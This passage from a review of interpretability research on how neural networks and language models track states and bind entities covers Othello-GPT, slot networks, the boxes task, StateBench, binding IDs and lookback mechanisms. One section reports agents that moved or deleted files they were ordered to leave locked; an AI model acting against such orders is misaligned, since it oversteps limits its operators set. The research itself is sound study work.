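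Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron, with the board and the last move as inputs. In layer 5, which mostly computes legal moves, the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons tied to one pattern that makes a square legal, such as a particular diagonal. Outside the middle of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The effect was specific but usually partial, so the network must have other ways to reach the same prediction.

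The network may not always need its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler cues.

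Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board features in seven other language models trained on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. But the training data matters a lot. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that an Othello-GPT trained on 20 million random games gives illegal moves less than about 7% probability, even at the end of a game. They contrast it with a version trained on championship games, which other researchers had examined. That version can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board, so it doesn't treat the same board as the same state.

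### Making one state out of many routes

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, studied what makes a network treat a state as the same whichever path led to it. Their abstract worlds have about a thousand numbered states and a few actions that each lead from every state to another. In one type of world, action $R$ undoes action $L$, so a network trained on $L$ leading from state 2 to state 1 should be able to infer that $R$ leads from 1 to 2. Detkov and Thomson left steps like this out of training and tested the network on them.

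They compared two kinds of training on the same paths, such as one that starts at 2, goes by $L$ to 1, and by $L$ again to 0. In *next-state training*, the network is given state 1 before it predicts state 0. In *compositional training*, it is given only the start and the two actions, and must predict both states. Networks given compositional training predicted 96% of held-out steps correctly in worlds with three kinds of rule (one action undoes another, two actions commute, or one action equals two others in sequence). Those given next-state training predicted less than 1% correctly, whether they were transformers or recurrent networks. This is compatible with the finding that transformers need to see the state at nearly every step to learn swaps, because compositional training still uses the intermediate states as targets, though not as input.

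A linear model shows why hiding them helps. Let a vector $x_s$ stand for each state and a matrix $M_a$ for each action, with a final matrix $U$ that reads out the answer. After actions $a$ and $b$, the compositional prediction is $UM_bM_ax_s$. Starting from the intermediate state $a(s)$ and taking only $b$ gives $UM_bx_{a(s)}$. Both must produce the same answer, which encourages

$$M_ax_s=x_{a(s)}.$$

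The result of one update has the same form as the input to the next, which Detkov and Thomson call a *shared state representation*. If every step has this property, going out by $L$ and back by $R$ returns the original vector, so $M_RM_L$ must be the identity. This also holds for the unseen steps. Next-state training doesn't require the two forms to match, because the network reads out each result immediately and starts again from a fresh input.

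However, compositional training failed on cycles. Suppose there are many separate circles of four rooms, and action $A$ always moves Mary one room clockwise. The training data includes all four steps for some circles but only three for others, and the network has to infer the missing step that closes the circle. This is simple with a shared state, because the complete circles give $M_A^4=I$ and the three visible steps of an incomplete circle give $x_3=M_A^3x_0$, so $M_Ax_3=x_0$. Transformers still got none of the missing steps right, even after ten times as much training.

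The outcome depended on what else could happen in the world.

| Second action | Match to a shared state | Missing steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| arbitrary | 0.73 | 0% |
| does nothing | 0.96 | 99% |
| commutes with $A$ | 0.95 | 96% |

A second action is necessary because $A$ is otherwise the only way out of room 3 and the only way into room 0. With those steps missing, room 3 never appears as a starting point and room 0 never appears as a result. An arbitrary second action fixes this, but combining it with $A$ can turn any pair of states into any other pair. If both actions are to work as matrices on one set of vectors, all pairs of states must then be equally far apart. Spacing 1,024 states equally requires 1,023 dimensions, and the transformers have a width of only 64.

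An action that commutes with $A$ can't scramble the states in this way. It takes whole circles to whole circles and keeps the rooms in order, so a compact arrangement remains possible. Updates to separate components, such as a sentence about Mary and a sentence about John, always commute, so a world made of such components automatically has this advantage. But updates can also commute when they change the same component, as moving Mary one room and moving her two rooms do.

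Detkov and Thomson checked that the missing shared state caused the failure. They fixed a transformer's input and output vectors so that $A$ acts as a single matrix, and applying it four times returns to the start. The transformer then got 95% of the missing steps right, even with an arbitrary second action.

These experiments measure whether a network has a consistent state, not whether it has separate parts. But the training method also matters for networks built with separate parts. Detkov and Thomson retrained, on the three bodies under gravity, the slotted network that Saanum and colleagues had used for comparison. Hiding the intermediate frames raised its accuracy ten steps ahead from 74% to 90%.

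### What built-in separation buys, and what it costs

Networks can form separate parts without slots, so the case for building slots in depends on how much they help. Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, using questions about pictures of several objects. They held back a fifth of the combinations of shape, size and material for the test. A standard vision network described each picture with 256 vectors, and a slotted version compressed the same description into seven slots. Transformers with two or five layers then learned to answer the questions. The table gives their accuracy on new combinations in the dataset where slots helped most. In the harder versions, training covered fewer combinations.

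| Training | Two layers, 256 vectors | Two layers, 7 slots | Five layers, 256 vectors | Five layers, 7 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| Hard | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Slots clearly helped the smaller transformer. For the larger one, the advantage mostly disappeared, and with varied training data the slots did worse, perhaps because seven vectors leave out detail that the larger transformer could have used. On the two other datasets, the slots gained at most 1.6 points and lost as many as 3.5. Kapl and colleagues also found that slots needed fewer training images. The entity network, by contrast, did badly with little data, but it had to learn its updates from scratch, while these slots came with a pretrained description of the picture.

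Slots also make a network easier to interpret. In an entity network with keys tied to words, the keys act as labels, so a researcher can look up Mary's cell by name. Othello-GPT has no such labels, and its representation of the board looked nonlinear until researchers probed for "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Slots help less when the network learns how to assign objects to them, because researchers still have to work out which object each slot tracks and what other information it contains.

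The drawback of slots is that the designer has to make decisions in advance that a network without slots can leave to training. One is the number of slots. Donninelli and Panizon used two or four, depending on the task, and their planner compares slots by position in the list, so objects that appear, disappear or trade places would cause problems. A fixed number would not suit a novel, which keeps introducing characters. The designer also has to decide what each slot represents. The transformers that used parity to track three shuffled objects did not divide the state into one part per object, although that division seems natural.

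## How well do language models track several entities?

Language models have no slots, so they must track however many people and objects a text introduces. The most direct test is to give them a text and ask what the situation is at the end.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a test that later experiments reuse. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to twelve changes. A change puts objects into a box, takes them out, or moves them to another box. The model reads the text as ordinary sentences and then completes a phrase such as "Box 2 contains". Here is an example, with the changes numbered in order.

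| Box | At the start | Changes | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car | (1) car removed, (3) plane added | plane |
| 1 | cross | none | cross |
| 2 | bag, machine | (4) map arrives from Box 6 | bag, machine, map |
| 3 | paper, string | (2) both removed, (6) coat added | coat |
| 4 | bill | (5) bill removed | nothing |
| 5 | apple, cash, glass | none | apple, cash, glass |
| 6 | bottle, map | (4) map goes to Box 2 | bottle |

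Boxes 1 and 5 need no tracking, because a model can copy their contents from the first sentence. Kim and Schuster had found that such easy cases inflated the results of an earlier probing study, so they scored each answer according to how many changes had affected the box. They also compared the models with a baseline that guesses up to three objects mentioned in the same clause as the box.

In 2023, only GPT-3.5 consistently did better than guessing. After seven changes to a box, it still gave the exact contents in more than a quarter of cases. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents. Training on large amounts of code seemed a likely reason for GPT-3.5's better results, since programming also requires knowing what each variable currently contains.

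*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this explanation by comparing open models with versions of the same models trained further on code. The code training clearly helped the DeepSeek model and the larger Llama 2 models, but it helped the smallest Llama 2 and Gemma models only a little. Further training on mathematics did not consistently help, though some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. The best model answered correctly for 64.9% of the boxes that had changed at least once. Scoring these boxes separately matters because a model can do well on unchanged boxes and badly on the rest, as the original Llama 7B did, with 97.9% and 4.3% correct.

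### Stories about tidying up

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, suspected that the boxes task measures something closer to running a program than to understanding a story. They generated short stories in which someone tidies a room. In one, Anna puts a postcard in a box and moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer. She finds a watch in the drawer and puts it in the box. The question is where the scarf is now.

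The stories come in five levels, from one object in one location to four objects in four locations. Drożdż and Heilbron gave the first four levels to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth when people had to name the location themselves, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose between two answers. These averages exclude anyone who scored below 50% on the task.

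More complex stories are also longer, so people might have forgotten what they read first. To check this, Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about within stories of the same level. If people remembered only recent mentions, they should have done better on the objects that came up last. The object's position made no significant difference, and after allowing for it, each additional level still reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 40%. This drop can't be attributed to the number of objects alone, because higher levels also add locations and moves, and the second level adds both without adding an object.

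The main test for the language models compared two continuations of the story, one of which takes the object from its correct location. A model passed if it gave that continuation the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion, and the model with 410 million was already at human level. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) were close to perfect at every level. Accuracy changed little whether the character was tidying away an ordinary object (a key), a made-up one (a "kel") or an implausible one (a volcano).

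In the boxes task, the smallest successful models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and extensive extra training on code. Differences between the tasks help explain the gap. Drożdż and Heilbron ask models where an object is, while the boxes task requires them to say what a container holds. In Drożdż and Heilbron's example stories, the last sentence that moves an object also names its new location, so a model only needs to find that sentence. For Box 2 above, a model has to combine the starting contents with what was added later.

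Choosing between two continuations is also easier than producing an answer. In some of the printed examples, the wrong continuation takes the object out of a container that the story never mentioned, and a model could reject it for that reason alone. When the Pythia models had to name the location themselves, they did no better than chance. On the same task, the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models scored 55.3% with one billion parameters and 93.5% with 32 billion. The threshold of 410 million parameters therefore applies to preferring the right continuation, and a model may need to be much larger to give the right answer. It also remains unclear whether models need to train on code, because the training data of both families includes some.

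The comparison with people also needs care, because a transformer has access to every word of the story when it answers, while these readers worked under time pressure and largely from memory. Kim and Schuster argue that a fair comparison would let people reread the text. They had no trouble with their own box task when they could reread it themselves.

### Long chains of updates

The strongest models can now track entities in short stories, but they still have difficulty with long sequences of certain updates. StateBench, the test from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, includes results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna. The models had to give the final values of 2 to 16 variables. One version replaces the variables with people in rooms and has sentences like "Taylor moves to Bob's current location."

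On StateBench, all four models did well when each update replaced the old value with a given new one. When updates added to the old value or swapped two values, accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An update usually takes 15 to 25 tokens, so even 10,000 tokens contain several hundred updates. StateBench uses the same sequences for every kind of update, so the drop comes from what the updates do rather than the number of entities.

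*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar, older result. The open model Mixtral answered 80% of questions correctly before any swaps. After ten swaps, it answered 40% correctly with three entities and 56% with five, so having more entities did not lower its accuracy.

Longer sequences also produce errors that separately updated components should prevent. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared ChatGPT's state at each step with its state at the previous step. As the number of steps grew, ChatGPT carried over more of its earlier mistakes, but it also changed more correct values that the latest step did not affect. An example of the second kind of error would be changing John's location when only Mary had moved.

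### Writing the state down

A model that reasons in writing can write down the state as it goes. Once it has written "Box 2: bag, machine, map", it can apply the next change to that line without going through the earlier changes again. This also lets it follow longer chains of updates than its fixed number of layers would otherwise allow.

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined a model trained to write out the values of a program's variables after every command. The test programs shuffled the values of five variables up to 128 times. The model's accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 shuffles, and GPT-5 also got worse with length. The errors usually began when the model copied the next command incorrectly, rather than when it wrote out the values, and they made all the later states wrong as well. When Rahmani inserted the correct command at each step, the model still had 90% accuracy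 after 128 shuffles. Writing out every state takes a great deal of text, and the model reached its token limit before finishing some ordinary programs.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with and without written reasoning, a comparison that the StateBench results lack for the larger frontier models. Each model acted as an agent managing four files, with orders to archive unlocked log files and leave locked files alone. Occasional messages announced that the lock on one file had been switched, without giving the new setting. The agent therefore had to work out, for each file separately, whether the lock had been switched an odd or even number of times since its last known setting.

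When Qwen3-8B did not use reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock. With reasoning, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning remained in its context. The rate stayed low even when Mouseli and Moayedi deleted all earlier reasoning before each turn, because in these eight-turn episodes the model could work out the locks again from the history. Earlier reasoning helped more in sixteen-turn episodes, where keeping all of it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

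Old notes can also cause errors. Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and a later message announced a switch. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when its notes were visible and in 10 when they were hidden. A written note stays in the context after the switch, like Mary's old entry at the word "bathroom", so the model has to detect that it is out of date. Fresh reasoning made the model respond more to the switch, but it still moved the locked file in 21 cases when its notes were visible.

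A model can still make mistakes when the text contains a correct, current record of the state. In a separate experiment on saved histories, Qwen3-8B ignored the lock in 49% of its attempts when it did not reason. An accurate table of all the locks lowered this to 32%, and letting the model write its own reasoning lowered it to 6%. The reasoning recorded the state and also connected it to what the agent should do next.

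### Information that was never written down

In all these tasks, the text determines the state, so a model can work it out without having stored it. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, studied a task where this is impossible. In hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters. A model acting as host may choose a word in its private reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn.

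Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e" and the player guesses "m". The correct answer is yes if the host's secret word is "game" and no if it is "lake". The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so a model that sees nothing else has the same probability of saying yes and can't be right in both. Baldelli and colleagues prove more generally that such a model can't both leave its secret undetermined by the conversation and answer consistently with it. The proof assumes the model is free to choose any word. A model that always chose "game", or derived its word from the player's first message by a fixed rule, could answer consistently without storing anything.

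Their experiment shows that actual models don't do this reliably. After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret word, and in the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the board. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. The table gives the share of 50 games that each model passed.

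| What the model keeps between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All its private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| A short private note, rewritten each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. Models using four existing memory systems scored 14% or below, because these systems store and search material from the conversation, and the secret word had never appeared there. In a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, private notes helped less consistently. Qwen3 32B passed no more than 20% of those games with any method, and often revealed the illness.

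### What a correct answer leaves open

Hangman reveals when a model has no stored state, because the model can't reconstruct it, but the boxes task gives no such sign. A model that correctly lists the bag, the machine and the map in Box 2 may be using separate directions, separate token positions or no stored state at all. Tang and colleagues found something close to the last of these. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge the same limit for their stories, since the algorithm can't be identified from a model's outputs.

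Mistakes are hardly more informative than correct answers. If the model leaves out the map, the directions representing two boxes may overlap, attention may have missed an entry, or the model may have failed to use the fourth change when it produced the answer.

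## How do language models keep one entity's attributes apart from another's?

Language models must keep entities' attributes apart even when those attributes never change. Suppose a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about Bob's country, a model needs the *binding* between each person and the right country, because a list of the people and countries would be the same if Alice and Bob swapped places. The weights can't supply this binding, since it appears only in the text, so it must be somewhere in the activations.

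### Binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* uses this example to test whether models attach matching binding IDs to an entity and its attribute. According to its hypothesis, the vector at each word is the sum of two parts, one for the word's content and one for the pair it belongs to:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k).$$

Here $e$ is an entity, $a$ is an attribute, and $k$ is the pair's number, counting from 0. The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the binding ID.

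| Word | Content | Binding ID |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | $f_E(\text{Alice})$ | $b_E(0)$ |
| France | $f_A(\text{France})$ | $b_A(0)$ |
| Bob | $f_E(\text{Bob})$ | $b_E(1)$ |
| Thailand | $f_A(\text{Thailand})$ | $b_A(1)$ |

To say where Bob lives, the model looks for the attribute with Bob's ID, finds Thailand and answers "Bangkok".

If this is right, the activations should be *factorizable*, meaning that the vectors at "France" hold everything about Alice's country that affects the model's answers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B by replacing those vectors with ones from a text about other people and countries. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice and still gave Bangkok for Bob. When they also replaced the vectors at "Alice", the model paired the new person with the new country, and it gave every answer roughly equal probability when asked about Alice.

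The model should also match words by their IDs wherever the words appear in the text, a property called *position independence*. LLaMA adds position information inside each attention layer, so an experimenter can change a word's apparent position without changing its vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people made almost no difference. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it raised the probability of the later country for both people, so it looks like a general preference for recent words rather than part of the binding.

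The most direct test swaps the IDs themselves. Nobody can read off $b_A(1)$, because it only ever appears as part of a sum, but the difference between two IDs is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors at the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average for the first country. The contents cancel out, which leaves

$$\Delta_A=b_A(1)-b_A(0).$$

They then added $\Delta_A$ at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand". France now had Bob's ID and Thailand had Alice's, so the model should have put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often its answers still agreed with the text.

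| Change to the activations | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length at the countries | 98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of IDs restores the correct answers because Alice and France match again, only with a different number.

Binding IDs behave more like coordinates than labels. Many mixtures of two IDs also work as IDs, but when two pairs have IDs that are close together, the model can no longer match attributes to entities. IDs also transfer between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs in a task with three people, where guessing gives 33% accuracy. IDs from the same task gave 88%. IDs from texts of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87%, so a binding ID doesn't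 just mark words in the same sentence. IDs from a task about colored shapes gave 71%.

In these experiments, the model stored facts at separate token positions, with the attribute and its ID in separate directions at each position. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors at "France", they held the vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand" fixed. If those later vectors contained a copy of Alice's old country, the model didn't use it. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the IDs by hand, so the experiments don't show whether a model would swap them itself after reading that Alice and Bob had swapped homes.

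Language models can also keep attributes apart without abstract binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task with options such as "A: Negative", a 13-billion-parameter model stored the letter and the option together at the end of the option's text.

The transformer architecture doesn't provide binding IDs, so models must learn them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to find out what this learning depends on. In their main task, the network saw three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and had to complete a new sequence in the same pattern. To test whether the networks represented the pattern abstractly, they replaced the average activation for one pattern with that for the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the answer changed in 5% of cases,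 even though the networks had learned the task. With 500 tokens or more, it changed in nearly all cases. Altering the architecture made little difference, and even plain multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, showed the same effect. Li and Webb report a similar result for binding IDs, which depended on varied training data and not on the architecture. This agrees with the evidence that networks can form separate parts without built-in slots.

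### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Binding IDs describe what the model stores, but not how it finds the right attribute to answer a question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills his with beer, and then Carla fills hers with coffee. The model is then asked what one of them believes a particular container holds.

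Researchers found a recurring pattern that they call a *lookback*. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. It stores one copy, the *address*, at an earlier word next to some content, the *payload*. It puts the other copy, the *pointer*, at a later word where it may need that content. Attention then compares the pointer with the addresses and fetches the payload from the one that matches.

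The reference information consists of *ordering IDs*, which record whether a character, object or drink came first or second in the story. Answering a question about Carla and her container takes two lookbacks, both from the last token of the prompt to the word "coffee".

| Lookback | Pointer and address | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | second character, second object | second drink |
| Answer | second drink | "coffee" |

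A patching experiment by Prakash and colleagues supports this account. They took a story in which the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, and the correct answer was "coffee". They also ran the model on a story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, where the correct answer was the first drink, "tea". Then they copied the last token's vector from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model output "tea", so by then the vector contained the answer itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer", which isn't the correct answer to either question. At those layers, the copied vector must have contained a pointer to the first drink.

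Similar experiments located the earlier steps. The ordering IDs are at the words for the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34 and reach the words for the drinks in layers 33 to 38. The answer lookback happens between layers 52 and 56. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. The other models tested were Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

Ordering IDs are compatible with position independence because the vector at "Carla" contains the information "second", which stays there when an experimenter changes the word's apparent position.

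Prakash and colleagues suggest that lookbacks are useful because a model processes the facts before the question. It can leave each fact where it is, with an address attached, and retrieve it only if the question requires it. The same seems to hold when a story includes the fact that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model creates another ID at the sentence stating this fact and uses it at the words of the question and answer to look up information about Carla. The evidence for exactly what it retrieves is preliminary, but what Bob has learned appears to reach the answer through a late lookup.

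### Several attributes for each entity

A person can have a birthplace as well as a home, so an ID for the person alone isn't enough to tell these attributes apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, gave models texts with several facts about each entity. One text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, then that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They took the vectors at the attribute words in a middle layer and looked for the directions that best predicted the entity's place in the order of entities and the relation's place in the order of relations.

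Two to five directions were enough. The attributes formed a grid when plotted along the main two, with entities ordered along one axis and relations along the other. Berlin would be in the cell for the second entity and second relation.

To test whether models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions like "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which require the model to infer the relation from the example. The probability of "Berlin" was highest when its vector lay in its own cell and fell as they moved the vector away. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions made Llama3-8B much less accurate, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. Shifting the vector at "Perm" by one step along the relation axis moved the model towards the answer for the next relation. Each fact is still at its own word, but its address has two parts in separate directions,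 and an experimenter can change one without the other.

### Longer lists of entities

Most early experiments on binding used only two or three entity-attribute pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 and found that models then rely less on order. They designed pairs of texts in which three ways of finding the answer give different results. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the last token's vector from the second text into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

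| Mechanism | What the copied vector points to | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |

A transformer needs the reflexive mechanism because it passes information only forwards. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer is "Tim", but the model processed "Tim" before it reached "tea", so it couldn't attach "tea" to "Tim" as an address. Instead, "tea" receives a pointer back to "Tim", which the model retrieves when it processes the question. To confirm that this is a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed "pie" in the second text to "cod", which doesn't appear in the first. The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied the vector before retrieval, but it did when they copied it one layer later.

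With 20 groups of entities, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there named an entity from a nearby group, as if the pointer were imprecise. If IDs are arranged in order, like the entities in Dai and colleagues' grid, neighbors have IDs that are close together, and Feng and Steinhardt found that models confuse such IDs.

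Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

The positional pointer to group $i_P$ gives a bell curve, which is wider when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive pointers each add a single spike, at $i_L$ and $i_R$. This formula was fitted to Gemma-2-2B's answers after patching, and its predictions were scored from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

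| Prediction | Similarity to the model's answers |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position pointing to exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position only, pointing to exactly one group | 0.44 |

Exact position does worse than equal probabilities because it gets no credit at all when the model chooses a neighboring group.

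These figures come from texts where the experimenters made the mechanisms point to different groups. In ordinary text they all point to the same group, so a model can answer correctly even when its positional information is blurred. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in their conference slides, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, that accuracy stayed above 98% as they added groups, while reliance on position dropped. This mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 10,000 tokens of padding, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could be why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

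In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions along which attention matches a later word to an earlier one. An attention score is the product of a query from the later word and a key from the earlier one. They averaged these query-key interactions over cases where the two words matched in one feature, then subtracted the average over cases where they didn't. In a one-head network with known features, swapping two words' keys along the resulting directions moved all the attention from one word to the other. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, the method found small sets of directions for binding.

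Language models vary widely in how many bindings they can recall. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models lists of entities with one assigned task each, followed by filler and a question. They defined capacity as the list length at which accuracy fell halfway from its one-entity level to chance. Capacity ranged from 3 to 24 entities across 29 models, and 24 was the most they could test. Size alone doesn't explain the range, because the Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In a more precise test of models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew as $N^{0.82}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so doubling the size would multiply capacity by about 1.8.

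All these texts state each fact once, so the models never had to choose between an old entry and a new one.

### Two entities at one position

The findings so far require each position to hold information only about its own entity. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether a single position can also hold information about other entities, which would be closer to the separate directions that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers.

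The researchers wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patient or brave, usually without naming it. The researchers recorded the layer 45 vector of the open model Qwen3-32B at the end of every sentence, which gave 32 vectors per prompt. They wanted to read the traits of all the characters described up to that point from each vector.

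An ordinary probe has one set of directions for the traits. That would fail if "Alice is patient" looks different at Alice's own sentences from how it looks at Bob's. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a *multi-slot probe*, which learns $K$ sets of directions, called slots, and a router for each character that chooses among them. For a vector $\mathbf h_t$ at position $t$, the router for character $e$ computes weights for the slots:

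$$\boldsymbol\alpha_{e,t}=\mathrm{softmax}(R_e^\top\mathbf h_t).$$

Each slot $k$ computes a score for every trait:

$$\mathbf z_{k,t}=W_k^\top\mathbf h_t.$$

The probe then combines the scores into probabilities for the character's trait:

$$\mathbf p_{e,t}=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{e,t,k}\,\mathbf z_{k,t}\Big).$$

All the characters share the matrices $W_k$, but each has its own router $R_e$. Training adjusts all the parameters together to predict the correct traits, without specifying a role for any slot.

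With four slots, two took on clear roles. Every character's router chose the same slot at that character's own sentences. Bogdan and Lindsey call this the *current-entity slot*. At the next character's sentences, the router chose another, the *prior-entity slot*. Bob's sentences therefore contain Bob's trait in the current-entity slot and Alice's in the prior-entity slot. When the text turns to Carol, Bob's trait moves to the prior-entity slot and Alice's moves out of it. The probe read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's well. It did much worse for earlier characters, except the first, whose trait remained readable far into the text.

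| Number of slots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% | 57.6% | 58.2% |

These averages look low because they include characters described much earlier. Each prompt gives 144 combinations of a vector and a character. The character is the current one in 32 of them and the previous one in 28. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed among the 15 traits for everyone else would score 27%. If it also got the previous character right, it would score 46%. The results for one and two slots are close to these figures, so the second slot adds roughly one more character. Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B gave similar results for one and two slots.

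The probe's weights for the two slots were only weakly correlated ($r=.11$), so it reads the same trait from largely different directions in each. The prior-entity slot also does not appear to be a rotated copy of the current-entity slot. A rotation would preserve the similarity between every pair of traits, such as "patient" and "calm", but Bogdan and Lindsey found that the similarities in the two slots were only loosely related ($r=.34$).

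The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Which slot a character occupies depends on where that character comes in the text, whereas an entity network reserves each cell for a particular entity.

### What the model uses the prior-entity slot for

Bogdan and Lindsey ran four interventions, with 200 trials each, to test whether the model uses this information. They used lists of six characters with one trait each. In one list, Zed is strong, Alice tall, Bob cool, Carol funny, David brave and Elaine organized.

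To test **order**, they asked the model who came after Alice. In a second version of the list, Alice and Carol traded places, so David came after Alice. They copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second version into the first. Alice's and Carol's sentences stayed the same, but the prior-entity information at David's sentence now referred to Alice. The model's answer shifted from Bob towards David. The effect was larger when they copied only attention keys than when they copied only the values that attention retrieves. This suggests that the model finds Bob by attending to the sentence whose previous character is Alice.

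To test **conflict**, they asked whether any neighboring characters had opposite traits. They changed the vector at "cool" by replacing the direction for "the previous character is tall" with the one for "the previous character is uncool". They didn't copy activations from a list with a conflict because those might already contain the conclusion that there is one. The edit made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the opposite edit made it less likely. Editing the input to the MLPs had this effect, but editing attention's keys and values did not, so the MLPs at Bob's sentence seem to compare the two slots.

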